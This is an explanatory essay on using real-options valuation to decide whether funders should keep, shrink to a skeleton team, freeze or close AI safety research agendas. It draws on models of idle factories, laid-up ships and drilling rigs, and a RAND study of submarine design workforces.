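# Real-options valuation of dormant and skeleton AI safety research teams

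## The decision to shrink, freeze or close a research agenda

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The foundations, governments and AI companies that fund this work sometimes decide that a line of research no longer deserves its budget. Real-options valuation, a method economists developed for investments such as mines and factories, estimates the value of being able to revise such a decision later. Applied to a research team, it estimates what a funder gains by keeping an agenda small or frozen instead of closing it.

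Suppose a funder supports a hypothetical alignment agenda with twelve researchers but no longer ranks it among the best uses of its money. The funder can keep paying all twelve. It can keep three as a skeleton team, a small group that continues the work after the agenda has lost priority, so that the team can expand later. It can make the agenda dormant, which means that nobody works on it, but somebody maintains its records, the funder knows who the former members are, and there is a written condition for reopening the work. Or it can close the agenda with no provision for reopening it, which option theorists call abandonment.

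A research agenda can be active with fewer than three full-time staff. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field, the researcher behind one agenda on the theory of agents put its staff at two full-time equivalents, averaged over the year.

### Why an agenda loses priority

A research agenda combines a problem, a method and a reason to think the method will help. It usually includes a theory of change (the steps by which the research would reduce risk), a general approach, some names and an estimate of staff numbers, as the entries in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* show. Some agendas are full reports, such as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which describes the strategic landscape of AI development and sets out research questions about it. A funder can lose faith in the method while the problem stays as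 serious as ever, so a downgrade need not be final.

Weak results are the most common reason to shrink, freeze or close a research agenda. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) recounts a famous case from AI itself. In 1973 the Lighthill Report in Britain concluded that no part of the field had delivered the impact once promised, and investment collapsed. Investment returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, but fell again by the end of that decade when those systems proved too expensive. It recovered after breakthroughs in deep learning around 2006. So a verdict based on weak results can be wrong, or right only for a while. But the second recovery took most of two decades, and an agenda that waits that long may reopen after its results have stopped mattering.

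A changed view of timelines, meaning the expected date of advanced AI, can end a research agenda even when its results are good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent methods now give earlier dates than before. Some heads of leading laboratories forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and on that schedule many preparations may not be ready in time. A ten-year theoretical programme looks like a poor investment to anyone who accepts those dates. But experts still disagree on substantive grounds, and the forecasts could move later again.

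Funders sometimes shrink, freeze or close a research agenda because a better rival appears. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, one ambition is to reverse-engineer a network completely. The 2025 *Shallow Review* also lists "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems. One such tool is the probe, a simple classifier that reads information off a model's internal activity. A funder who finds the pragmatic approach persuasive will move people off complete reverse-engineering, but will want them back if the lightweight tools miss hidden goals that only a fuller account of the network would expose.

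### The parts of the option

A financial option is a small investment that buys the right to invest later. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) applies this idea to organisations, where small investments let managers act on later opportunities. More precisely, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make or reverse an investment later at a cost. In the example, the investment is the full twelve-person programme, and the funder pays each year for the right to restart it.

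That yearly payment is the carrying cost. It goes mostly to salaries and computing for a skeleton team, and to record-keeping and occasional contact with former members for a dormant agenda. Salaries understate the carrying cost of very good researchers, who could be doing other work. *Case for emergency response teams*, a proposal for a standing group of crisis researchers, concedes that the most sought-after people may lose too much by being "benched". As an alternative, it suggests an on-call reserve that trains yearly to stay ready.

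To exercise the option, the funder pays for the research programme and also bears the re-entry cost, which is the money and time needed to bring the agenda back to full strength. The time part, called the rebuild time, runs from the decision to reopen until the team is at full strength.

The option expires at the deadline, the date after which the agenda's results can no longer affect how advanced AI turns out. Unlike a financial option's expiry date, the deadline is unknown, so the useful quantity is the deadline hazard, h, the chance per year that the deadline arrives given that it has not arrived yet. If h is constant, the mean wait is 1/h years, or ten years at a hazard of 10 percent a year.

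The payoff is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how a regulator might pace AI development. The model depends on the unknown productivity of safety research, since extra time adds protection only if the research works. The evidence rate, λ, is the average number of times per year that enough evidence on this question would arrive to decide between reopening and closing, so λ = 0.5 means once every two years on average. The funder also has to supply its own figure for what success is worth, because no market prices a solved alignment problem.

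A trigger is the level of some observed quantity, such as a method's success rate on current models, at which the funder does best to expand, suspend or close an agenda. Hysteresis occurs when a decision stays in place after its cause has reversed, because switching is costly. For example, an agenda closed over one bad result may stay closed after a good one.

Many small teams are not real options. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) repeats a warning from the management literature that an option requires a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision. A team of three researchers is not an option if its funder has set aside no money and assigned nobody to review the case.

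### A losing project that is worth keeping open

The option can have value even when the project does not, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the programme needs all twelve researchers for three more years, at $0.5 million each per year, for a total of $18 million. It has a 20 percent chance of success, which would be worth $60 million to the funder, and failure would be worth nothing. Committing to the three years now has an expected value of 0.2 × $60 million − $18 million = −$6 million, so the funder should not commit.

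Now suppose that an outside experiment will settle in one year whether the method works. The funder can spend $1.5 million to keep three researchers for that year. If the method works, the funder pays a re-entry cost of $3 million and the $18 million for the programme, and receives results worth $60 million, a gain of $39 million. Otherwise it closes the team. The expected value is 0.2 × 39 − 1.5 = $6.3 million. The research itself is no better than before, and the expected value is higher because the funder avoids spending $18 million in the four cases out of five in which the method fails.

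Only part of the $6.3 million comes from keeping the skeleton team, because a funder who closes today could still recruit a new group after good news. If that costs $15 million instead of $3 million, closing now and restarting if warranted is worth 0.2 × (60 − 18 − 15) = $5.4 million, so the three researchers add only $0.9 million.

| Choice now (all figures in $ million) | Net result if the method works (20%) | Net result if it fails (80%) | Expected value |
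|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to all twelve for three years | +42.0 | −18.0 | −6.0 |
| Keep all twelve for one year, then decide | +42.0 | −6.0 | +3.6 |
| Keep three for one year, then decide | +37.5 | −1.5 | +6.3 |
| Close, and start afresh after good news | +27.0 | 0.0 | +5.4 |

A skeleton team is better than closure when the probability of reopening, multiplied by the re-entry cost the team saves, exceeds its carrying cost. Here the expected saving is 0.2 × $12 million = $2.4 million, and the carrying cost is $1.5 million. With the other figures unchanged, the skeleton team is the best option in the table when the chance of success is between 12.5 and 50 percent. Below that range the funder should close the agenda, and above it the funder should keep all twelve researchers while it waits. The same test can compare the skeleton team with dormancy. If a dormant agenda costs $0.1 million a year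 to maintain, keeping the three researchers has to save at least $7 million more in re-entry costs than dormancy would.

The test does not depend on the value of success, provided that it is large enough to justify reopening in either case. This matters because people often defend small safety teams by pointing to the size of the stakes. Tewari, who models companies deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait, proves that a wider spread of outcomes around the same average raises the value of waiting and of piloting, but not of committing immediately. Similarly, if the 20 percent chance of $60 million in the example becomes a 10 percent chance of $120 million, the full commitment is still worth −$6 million, while the skeleton team rises to $8.4 million. Closure with a fresh start rises further, to $8.7 million, because the funder reopens less often and is therefore less likely to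 benefit from the re-entry costs that a skeleton team saves.

The size of the stakes matters again if a fresh start could take too long. If the extra time makes it miss the deadline in one case out of ten, closure loses a tenth of the $120 million, on average, whenever the method works. Its value then falls to $7.5 million, and the skeleton team is again the better option. The calculations above ignore this risk, as well as interest and the harm of a year's delay. They also assume that the experiment happens whatever the funder does, which overstates the value of closure if only the agenda's own members would run it.

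Ranking the choices by expected value suits a philanthropic funder better than it suits most firms. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, aimed to be risk neutral because a funder whose grants fail faces nothing equivalent to bankruptcy.

### What the published models value

No published work appears to estimate the monetary value of a dormant safety team. Searches of the arXiv preprint archive and the wider web in October 2026 found none, though they would have missed internal memos at foundations or laboratories. Economists have applied option theory to advanced AI, but they price the AI itself rather than a safety team.

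In the model of Gries and Naudé, a firm or agency spends a constant amount on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. The profit it could earn by launching jumps after breakthroughs and drops after backlashes. At every moment, the firm compares the value of launching, minus everything it has spent, with the value of waiting. It launches once potential profit reaches a threshold. Safety is one of the product qualities that further development might improve. The firm can abandon the project, but it cannot shrink it to a remnant and rebuild it later.

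Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, prices the option to deploy AGI in a race between two states. The first to deploy receives

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

where V is the economic value of AGI, S the rival's share of it, π the probability that the system is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. The rival suffers D as well, so D cancels when a player compares leading with following, and both may race to deploy at an expected loss. Safety research enters through π = 1 − e^(−aτ), in which τ is the time before deployment and a is a learning rate. It is a clock, in other words. It has no staff or budget, and the only way to do less of it is to deploy sooner. A later draft, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a comparison with what a social planner would choose, and still values deployment.

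*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer, because it models safety research as producing something that lasts. A laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and the safety share builds a stock of knowledge that scales down every later hazard. In a scenario where full-speed development ends in catastrophe with 75 percent probability, shifting compute from customers to safety research early lowers that probability to 51 percent. These numbers rest on assumed risks, as Gan says, but they suggest a disadvantage of pausing research that the two-outcome calculations omit, which is that knowledge gained early protects for longer. However, a laboratory in this model can raise or lower a share of compute at will, so the model omits re-entry cost, on which the case for a skeleton team depends.

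Other work on options is less relevant here. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) values companies, and Tewari assumes a firm can wait without paying to stay ready. *Radical Optionality* argues, without a mathematical model, that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate later.

Arguments about research capacity are informal. Karnofsky wrote that building staff capacity in causes outside the current best guess would let the foundation "quickly and significantly ramp up" support if its views changed. *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, retains this point in a short paragraph, without a calculation. In management research, Garud and Nayyar (1994) argue in *Transformative capacity* that firms need to choose which technologies to keep, maintain them, and reactivate them when required.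 A well-run dormant agenda would involve much the same steps.

The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the most direct statement of the option-value argument, which favours continuing safety research of doubtful worth because a programme is much easier to stop than to start. It also calls for someone to model the value of safety research and estimate the parameters. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because stopping an activity can be very hard once people earn their living from it. The post's author found this reasonable. The objection is serious because the skeleton team's downside is limited only if the funder actually closes it after bad news. In the example with a 20 percent chance of success, a funder who took nine months too long to close the team would lose the skeleton team's whole $0.9 million advantage over closure.

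## How option theory values capacity that can be stopped and restarted

The economic models of AI described so far leave out re-entry cost, but economists who study ships, mines and factories have worked with it for decades. In the standard model, from Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), a firm facing a fluctuating price should start production when the price rises to an upper trigger and stop when it falls to a lower one.

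The model applies to a research agenda if the price stands for the funder's estimate of what a year of the full team's work is worth. The running cost is then the full team's yearly budget, and the entry cost is the re-entry cost.

### An idle firm and an active firm

The firm in the model produces one unit a year at a running cost w. It pays an entry cost k to start and, in the central case, nothing to stop, and it discounts future money at an interest rate ρ. The price P follows a geometric Brownian motion, meaning its percentage changes over successive short periods are independent and have a constant spread, called the volatility, σ. In the central case w = 1, k = 4, ρ is 2.5 percent a year, σ = 0.1 and the price has no trend, so entry costs as much as four years of production and the price typically moves by about 10 percent in a year.

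A firm that ignored uncertainty would add the yearly interest on the entry cost, 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, to the running cost. It would enter when the price exceeded this full cost of 1.1 and leave when the price fell below the running cost of 1.

Dixit treats the idle firm and the active firm as two assets, each containing an option on the other. An idle firm owns the right to become active by paying a cost k. An active firm owns its profits and the right to become idle again, so valuing either firm requires valuing the other.

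An idle firm earns nothing, so the only return to its owner is the expected growth of its value. That growth has to equal the interest the owner could earn elsewhere:

½σ²P²V₀″ = ρV₀

Here V₀ is the value of the idle firm at price P, and V₀″ is the curvature of that value as the price changes. Because this curvature is positive, the idle firm gains more from a price rise than it loses from an equal fall, so random movements raise its expected value even when the price has no trend. The value must approach zero as the price does, which leaves the solution V₀ = AP^β, where A is a constant still to be found and β is 2.79 in the central case.

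An active firm earns P − w a year as well, so its value V₁ satisfies

½σ²P²V₁″ + P − w = ρV₁

and the solution is V₁ = P/ρ − w/ρ + BP^(−α), with α equal to 1.79 and B a second unknown constant. The first two terms are the value of producing for ever. The last term is the value of the right to stop, which grows as the price falls.

The values of the active and idle firm must meet two conditions at each trigger. Value matching requires that the firm neither gain nor lose by switching, so the active firm must be worth exactly k more than the idle firm at the entry trigger, and the two must be worth the same at the exit trigger. Smooth pasting requires that the two value curves also have the same slope. Otherwise, as Weeds (1999) explains in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, the curves would meet at a kink, and the firm could do better by waiting a moment to see which way the price moved and entering only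 if it rose.

These four equations determine A, B and the two triggers. They have no general closed-form solution, so a computer has to solve them. In the central case, the firm enters when the price rises to 1.47, a third above its full cost, and exits when the price falls to 0.77, 23 percent below its running cost.

The firm would lose value by entering before the price reaches the entry trigger. At a price of 1.1, producing for ever is worth 4, which equals the entry cost, and the right to stop later is worth another 6.5. Entering would therefore have a net value of 6.5. An idle firm at the same price is worth 8.3, because it can wait for a better price or never enter, so entering would lose 1.8, almost half of the entry cost. At the exit trigger of 0.77, producing for ever is worth −9.4 and the right to stop is worth 12.4. The active firm is therefore worth 3.0, the same as the idle firm,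 so it is indifferent between producing and stopping.

### Hysteresis and volatility

When the price is between 0.77 and 1.47, whether the firm should produce depends on whether it is already active. If the price rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and then returns to 1.2, an idle firm enters during the rise and stays active after the fall, although it would not have entered at 1.2. This effect is called hysteresis. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed it in real firms, which wait until the price is well above long-run average cost before they invest and stay in business for long periods while making operating losses.

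Hysteresis makes a funder's behaviour hard to judge from outside. An unbiased funder who faces a re-entry cost would keep a closed agenda closed after good news, but the agenda's researchers might take this for prejudice.

The gap between the triggers grows with volatility. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) gives triggers for a firm with the same interest rate and running cost as Dixit's but an entry cost of 1. It also gives them for a firm that must wait six years between deciding to enter and starting production.

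| Volatility of the price | Exit trigger, no delay | Entry trigger, no delay | Exit trigger, six-year delay | Entry trigger, six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 2.75 | 0.21 | 1.08 |

Without a delay, a funder whose estimate of an agenda's value swings widely should be slower to close or reopen it than a funder whose estimate is steady. The same bad result should lead to closure less often in a young field, where the next result could reverse it.

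A delay between deciding to reopen and starting production weakens the case for waiting. If production starts six years after the decision, a firm that waits for a very high price may miss it. A firm that commits early can still stop at the end of the delay if the price has fallen. The delay lowers the price that triggers entry from 1.24 to 1.15 at a volatility of 0.1, and from 1.41 to 1.15 at 0.2. This is a reason to start recruiting for a research agenda with a long rebuild time on weaker evidence than would justify reopening a team that could assemble overnight.

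The effect is modest when entry is expensive. With data on an oil tanker that takes three years to build, Sødal found that the delay lowered the trigger for ordering one by only 1.2 percent. He also corrected a calculation error in an earlier paper by Bar-Ilan and Strange, which had reported that a delay could make a firm facing moderate uncertainty invest sooner than a firm facing none. At the level of uncertainty for which they reported this effect, the delay would have to exceed twelve years.

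### Rust and rustproofing

Dixit assumes that a firm loses its capacity as soon as it stops producing, so a firm that stops for a week must pay the full entry cost again to restart. Its equivalent in research funding is a closed team. Real capacity decays more slowly, and research capacity decays as former members take other jobs and forget details that nobody wrote down.

He adds that a firm could pay for "rustproofing", accepting a higher running cost in return for a lower cost of re-entry. Keeping a skeleton team is an example of this trade.

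Sødal works out the trade-off between entry cost and running cost, which Dixit leaves aside. In one of his examples, the firm can reduce its running cost by spending more on each entry. A firm certain to produce for ever should increase entry spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of running cost in present value, which in this example means spending about 4.5. A firm that may stop should spend only 3.6, because it loses the investment whenever it exits. In Sødal's examples where the firm switches more often, it should spend even less on entry, by up to 39 percent compared with the firm that never stops. A firm that may stop should therefore spend less on entry, even though running then costs more. Rustproofing involves the same trade-off.

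Lowering the cost of re-entry reduces hysteresis less than proportionally. If the firm in Dixit's model pays 0.4 to enter instead of 4, it still waits until the price is about 15 percent above its full cost, which is now 1.01, and exits only when the price is about 13 percent below its running cost. Cutting the entry cost by 90 percent narrows the gap between the entry and exit prices by less than 60 percent. Therefore, even if a skeleton team made reopening almost free, the funder should still leave the team as it is over a range of evidence, including some good news.

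### Suspension with upkeep

Dixit's firm has two states, and idle capacity costs nothing to hold in either. Modelling a skeleton team or a dormant agenda requires a third state, in which production has stopped but the owner still pays for upkeep. Mossin studied this state in 1968 for ships laid up when freight rates are low, and Brennan and Schwartz did so in 1985 for a mine. Chapter 7 of *Investment under Uncertainty*, the 1994 textbook by Dixit and Pindyck, combines the decisions to build, suspend, restart and scrap in one model, which Sødal sets out and extends.

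The model has four trigger prices, which from highest to lowest are those at which the owner should build, restart, suspend and scrap. Suspension saves the running cost but adds the upkeep, so the owner saves only the difference. The suspend and restart triggers are therefore those of the two-state model, with the running cost replaced by the running cost minus the upkeep. They do not depend on the cost of building or scrapping.

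Suspending is better than running when the price is below the suspend trigger, and better than closing as long as the price is above the scrap trigger. This range exists only if upkeep is low enough. Otherwise, as the price falls, an active firm closes outright before it reaches the price at which it would suspend, so it never uses the option to suspend.

The table below applies this test to Dixit's central case. A fresh start costs 4, a restart after suspension costs 0.4, and suspending and closing are free.

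| Yearly upkeep as a share of running cost | Suspend below | Restart above | Close below | Start afresh above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
| 10 percent | 0.78 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 12 percent or more | never | – | 0.77 | 1.47 |

When upkeep is 5 percent of running cost, the owner maintains idle capacity over a wide range of low prices. At 10 percent, that range nearly disappears, even though restarting still costs only a tenth as much as starting from scratch. Higher upkeep also lowers the price at which the owner restarts, because staying idle costs more.

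If upkeep is high enough, suspension is not worthwhile even when restarting is free. An owner who could restart for free would suspend when the price fell below running cost minus upkeep. With running cost set at 1 and upkeep at 25 percent of it, that price is 0.75, but on Dixit's central figures the firm has already closed at 0.77. Keeping three researchers from a team of twelve costs 25 percent of the full salary bill, so on these figures a funder should never keep them solely to preserve the option of restarting the team.

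This result depends heavily on volatility. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the closure trigger falls to about 0.66, and the highest upkeep that could ever be worth paying rises from 23 percent of running cost to about a third. Keeping a skeleton team made sense in the earlier example because one experiment would settle within a year whether the method was worth a great deal or nothing, a far larger swing than 10 percent. A skeleton team is also easier to justify than a laid-up ship, because the ship carries no cargo while the three researchers still produce research. The funder should subtract the value of that research from their upkeep.

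#### Evidence from ships and drilling rigs

Published applications show that lay-up can be worthwhile by only a narrow margin. Sødal reports the textbook's case of a medium-sized oil tanker, whose price is nine times its annual operating cost and whose upkeep in lay-up is a little over a ninth of operating cost. Lay-up is worthwhile on these figures, but would not be if upkeep were 40 percent higher.

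When Sødal added a realistic three-year delay in building a replacement, the margin rose to 50 percent. In another of his examples, upkeep is 10 percent of running cost and new capacity costs one or two years of running cost. Suspension then never pays if the owner can build instantly, but it does if building takes six years. A long rebuild time therefore favours keeping capacity idle over closing it, even without counting the work lost in the meantime.

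Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied the same model to drillships after the 2014 oil price crash. They put the running cost of a large drillship at $45.6 million a year, lay-up upkeep at $5.5 million a year, reactivation at $60 million and a new vessel at $346.5 million. They concluded that owners should scrap a ship rather than lay it up if upkeep exceeded about $7 million a year or reactivation cost more than about $85 million.

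Their triggers also clearly show hysteresis. When they wrote at the end of 2018, an average drillship earned $113,750 a day after allowing for idle days, less than its running cost of $125,000. By their figures, an owner should lay up an active ship only if earnings fall below about $69,000 a day, and reactivate a laid-up ship only if they rise above about $203,000. Between those levels, whether a ship should work depends on whether it is already working.

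When volatility is low, there may be no case for suspension. Martin and Brandão found that lay-up was optimal only if the volatility of drillship earnings exceeded about 30 percent a year, and they estimated actual volatility at 36 percent. An owner who expects conditions to stay roughly as they are has little reason to pay for the chance of a recovery. The same applies to a research agenda whose prospects look poor but stable.

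Owners of drilling rigs also lay them up in two ways, which correspond closely to a skeleton team and a dormant agenda. In warm stacking, the owner dismisses part of the crew and keeps the rig ready to work, while in cold stacking the owner dismisses the whole crew and stores the rig at minimum expense. Warm stacking costs more each year but less to reverse, so owners generally use it for short periods. At the end of 2018, 34 of the world's 109 drillships were warm-stacked and 18 were cold-stacked. Martin and Brandão modelled only cold stacking, and suggest modelling both as future work. A funder choosing between a skeleton team and dormancy would need that larger model, or at least a rough guess at how long the pause will last.

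In these models, an owner who scraps a ship can order a new one. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, studied a firm that can never return once it leaves. They found that even for such a firm, suspension is optimal only if both the trend and the uncertainty of the price are large enough.

They also found that when suspension is worthwhile, there are some prices at which the firm should keep producing at a loss, then close for good if the price falls further or suspend if it rises enough. A likely reason is that maintaining idle capacity pays off only if the price recovers, so a firm should do it only when recovery is reasonably close. For a funder, this would mean that a struggling agenda could deserve a skeleton team after moderately good news and closure after more bad news. Funders who offer a skeleton team as a gentler form of closure whenever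 an agenda disappoints would then be keeping teams in the cases where they are worth least.

### What does not carry over to research

The most obvious difference is that research has no market price. Martin and Brandão estimated volatility from eight years of monthly earnings data and tested whether those earnings followed a geometric Brownian motion. A research funder has only a few internal reviews, written by people whose standards may have changed between reviews, and cannot easily tell a change in the agenda from a change of reviewer. Since both triggers depend on volatility, nobody knows precisely where they lie for a research agenda.

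Sødal calculated a firm's expected profit for every pair of entry and exit triggers, including wrong ones. When volatility was low and switching was expensive, profit was very sensitive to the entry trigger, but the exit trigger mattered little as long as it was fairly low. When volatility was higher, mistakes in either trigger reduced profit less because the price soon moved to the right level anyway. If research agendas resemble his examples, a funder should put more effort into deciding when to reopen an agenda than exactly when to stop it.

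The assumed path of the price is also a poor fit. A funder's estimate of an agenda's chance of success cannot rise above 100 percent, and it tends to jump when an experiment succeeds or a proof fails, rather than drift a little every day. It should also have no predictable trend, because a funder who expected the estimate to rise would have reason to raise it immediately. In the result of Guerra and colleagues, suspension needs a sufficiently strong trend, which would have to come from outside the estimate, for example because more capable AI systems make a method easier to test.

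Dixit's firm can also switch as often as it likes and wait forever. A research team can do neither, because researchers who have been dismissed and rehired once may refuse to return a second time, and a safety agenda has a deadline. Sødal describes work by Ekern on a firm with a limited number of switches. The fewer switches the firm has left, the higher its entry trigger and the lower its exit trigger. A funder who can reopen an agenda only once should therefore be slower both to close it and to reopen it than Dixit's model implies.

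Option theory gives its most objective values when investors can trade assets that rise and fall with the project. They can then build a portfolio with the same payoffs as the option, and its price is the option's value whatever their attitude to risk. No portfolio of shares or commodities tracks the value of solving an alignment problem. The equations still work if the funder supplies its own discount rate and is risk neutral, as Open Philanthropy aimed to be, but they then give the option's value to that funder. Another funder with different beliefs could calculate a different value for the same team.

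A research programme may produce nothing for years and then a single important result, unlike a factory, which sells something every day. Weeds adapted Dixit's model to this situation. In her model, a firm pays a set-up cost and a yearly cost for research, makes its discovery at a random time and immediately sells the patent for a lump sum. The patent's market value fluctuates like the price in Dixit's model. The firm can abandon the research and resume it later by paying the set-up cost again.

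In Weeds's main example, research breaks even when the patent is worth 1. With the same costs and volatility, Dixit's model of steady production gives an entry trigger of 1.31 and an exit trigger of 0.80. The research firm should wait to start until the patent is worth 2.36 and abandon the work at 1.06, when the research still has a positive expected profit. Weeds calls this reverse hysteresis because the firm leaves too early by the conventional standard instead of too late.

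A firm may stop research while the patent is worth little because it can sell its discovery only once. If it succeeds then, it loses the chance to succeed later, when the patent might be worth more. This incentive to stop is strongest when set-up costs are low and discovery is likely to come quickly. With high set-up costs, the usual hysteresis returns.

This argument for abandoning profitable research applies poorly to AI safety. A funder can keep an alignment result until it becomes useful, rather than having to sell it on the day it arrives, so discovering it early wastes nothing. A funder who stopped a promising agenda to save the discovery for a better moment would gain nothing and would risk missing the deadline.

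Triggers are still hard to apply in practice when output is lumpy. Dixit's rule assumes that the firm always knows the current price. The owner of a drillship can look up the day rate, but a research programme close to a breakthrough and one that will never succeed may look the same from one year to the next. A funder has to choose a substitute for the price, such as performance on a test that the method should eventually pass, and a poor substitute makes the trigger unreliable.

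## What is lost when a team disbands and what a small team preserves

Option models treat re-entry cost as a single sum, but for a research agenda it has several parts. The funder has to pay to find researchers and persuade them to join, and then loses output while they learn. The new team also has to regain tacit knowledge, which researchers have but never wrote down, such as how to tell a failed method from a badly tuned one. Old code and data have to work again, and the agenda needs a reputation good enough to attract money and applicants a second time. Rebuild time depends on all of these, because a team cannot train people before it has hired them.

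Written records preserve some of these parts much better than others.

| Part of re-entry cost | What records can save | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Names of former members and a description of each role | Staying in touch, and judging new candidates |
| Training | Tutorials, reading lists and worked examples | Supervision and correction |
| Tacit knowledge | Logs of failed experiments and reasons for past choices | Judging which results to trust and what to try next |
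| Code and data | Complete copies with instructions for running them | Repairs when other software or AI models change |
| Reputation | Published results and an honest account of the pause | Somebody who can answer for the agenda |
| Rebuild time | A faster search and set-up | Experienced staff who can teach newcomers |

A well-run dormant agenda preserves most of what is in the middle column, and a skeleton team can preserve what is in both columns. If a team closes, only what its members happened to publish or store survives.

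Garud and Nayyar explain why a firm might pay to maintain technology it has no current use for. Technologies and their markets develop at different speeds, so a technology may be ready years before anyone wants it. Similarly, researchers may develop a safety method before AI systems are capable enough to test it on.

Some types of knowledge survive a pause better than others. *Reactivation of idled resources in uncertain environments*, a draft study of Texas oil drillers, argues that simpler work is easier to standardise and write down, so an interruption damages it less than advanced work. If the same is true of research, good records may be enough to resume an agenda that consists of running a standard test on each new model. They would help less with a half-finished theory if only two people know the next step and neither has written it down.

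Some costs of restarting a team would have arisen even without a pause. In a study of submarine designers, the American research organisation RAND observed that design software changes too often for a shipyard to keep an old version running through a gap in design work, and that the yard would have to pay for updates anyway. Research code written for particular AI models also goes out of date, so a funder should not count the cost of updating it as a cost of closure.

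### Two policies for a gap in submarine design

RAND carried out the study for the US Navy in 2007. Two shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News, had the experience to design nuclear submarines. Work on the Virginia class was ending and, for the first time, the Navy had no new class to follow it. A new design takes about 15 years and 15,000 to 20,000 person-years at the main shipyard. Electric Boat assessed that nearly 40 percent of the technical skills take at least five years of experience to develop.

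The study compares two policies. Under "do nothing", a yard cuts staff as existing work runs out, then hires again when the next design begins. Under "do something", it stops cutting at a chosen number and keeps that core through the gap. "Do nothing" is less drastic than closing a research agenda, since Electric Boat expected other projects to need at least 400 designers and engineers throughout the gap.

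RAND simulated the workforce quarter by quarter, tracking workers by skill, age and experience. In each period some workers leave or retire, others gain experience, and the yard hires or dismisses people to match its planned work. A gap is expensive in the simulation for three reasons:

- The yard can hire only a limited fraction of its existing staff in each period, so a small workforce grows slowly.
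- Newcomers produce less than experienced workers.
- Newcomers advance only as fast as mentors can teach them. If two experienced workers can each teach three people and there are fifteen beginners, only six of the fifteen, or 40 percent, move up in that period.

Unfinished work carries over to the next period, and each 1 percent of delay adds 1 percent to the cost of the design. This cost rule fits the history of the Ohio and Virginia submarine classes well, but it would have understated the overruns on the American Seawolf and the British Astute.

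The central case assumes that the next design starts in 2014, lasts 15 years and needs about 35 million hours of work, like the Virginia class.

| Result in the central case | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay under "do nothing" | about 3 years | about 7 years |
| Least-cost core | 800 people | 1,050 people |
| Cost of keeping the core through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
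| Total cost of the gap and the design, with the core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the design under "do nothing" | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping the core | 10 percent | 36 percent |

The cores are total staff numbers that include the workers needed for other projects during the gap, according to *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the study. Newport News gains more from keeping a core partly because its work on a new aircraft carrier would end around 2015, leaving fewer people to rebuild from.

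A retained core can be too large. At Electric Boat, keeping more than about 1,400 people would cost more than letting the staff go and rebuilding.

#### How the core changes with workload and start date

The least-cost size for the core depends on the size of the next project. In the simulation, increasing or decreasing the design work by 30 percent generally changes the least-cost core by about 30 percent in the same direction. The project's start date has little effect. If the workload is unchanged, the least-cost core stays between 750 and 850 at Electric Boat and between 1,000 and 1,050 at Newport News for any start between 2009 and 2018.

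Each extra year of waiting adds about $100 million to the cost of keeping the core at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport News. But a later start also makes "do nothing" more expensive, because the yards' other work runs out and fewer experienced people remain. With a start in 2018, keeping a core saves 28 to 31 percent at Electric Boat and 41 to 46 percent at Newport News, depending on the workload.

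A funder could therefore estimate how many researchers to keep without knowing when the agenda will reopen. The study is a poor guide to whether to keep any at all, because RAND assumed that the Navy was certain to design another submarine.

Its figures allow a rough correction. Suppose the next design goes ahead with probability p, and the yard finds out only at the end of the gap. Keeping the core costs Electric Boat $0.6 billion, plus $2.9 billion if the design goes ahead. Without the core, it spends $3.9 billion if the design goes ahead and nothing otherwise. Keeping the core is cheaper on average only if 0.6 + 2.9p is less than 3.9p, which requires p to exceed 60 percent. The same calculation for Newport News gives a threshold of 30 percent.

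A smaller core might be worthwhile at lower probabilities of reopening. But at the 20 percent chance in the earlier example, a core of either size would not be justified on cost alone. The calculation leaves out the value of finishing three or seven years sooner, which could be large for research with a deadline.

#### How far to trust the result

The yards supplied the data on hiring, productivity and labour costs, and they would have received the money for any core. RAND checked the figures against those of other shipyards and varied them. The least-cost core rises to 1,000 at Electric Boat and 1,300 at Newport News if productivity, hiring and staff losses are slightly worse, and falls to 650 and 750 if they are slightly better.

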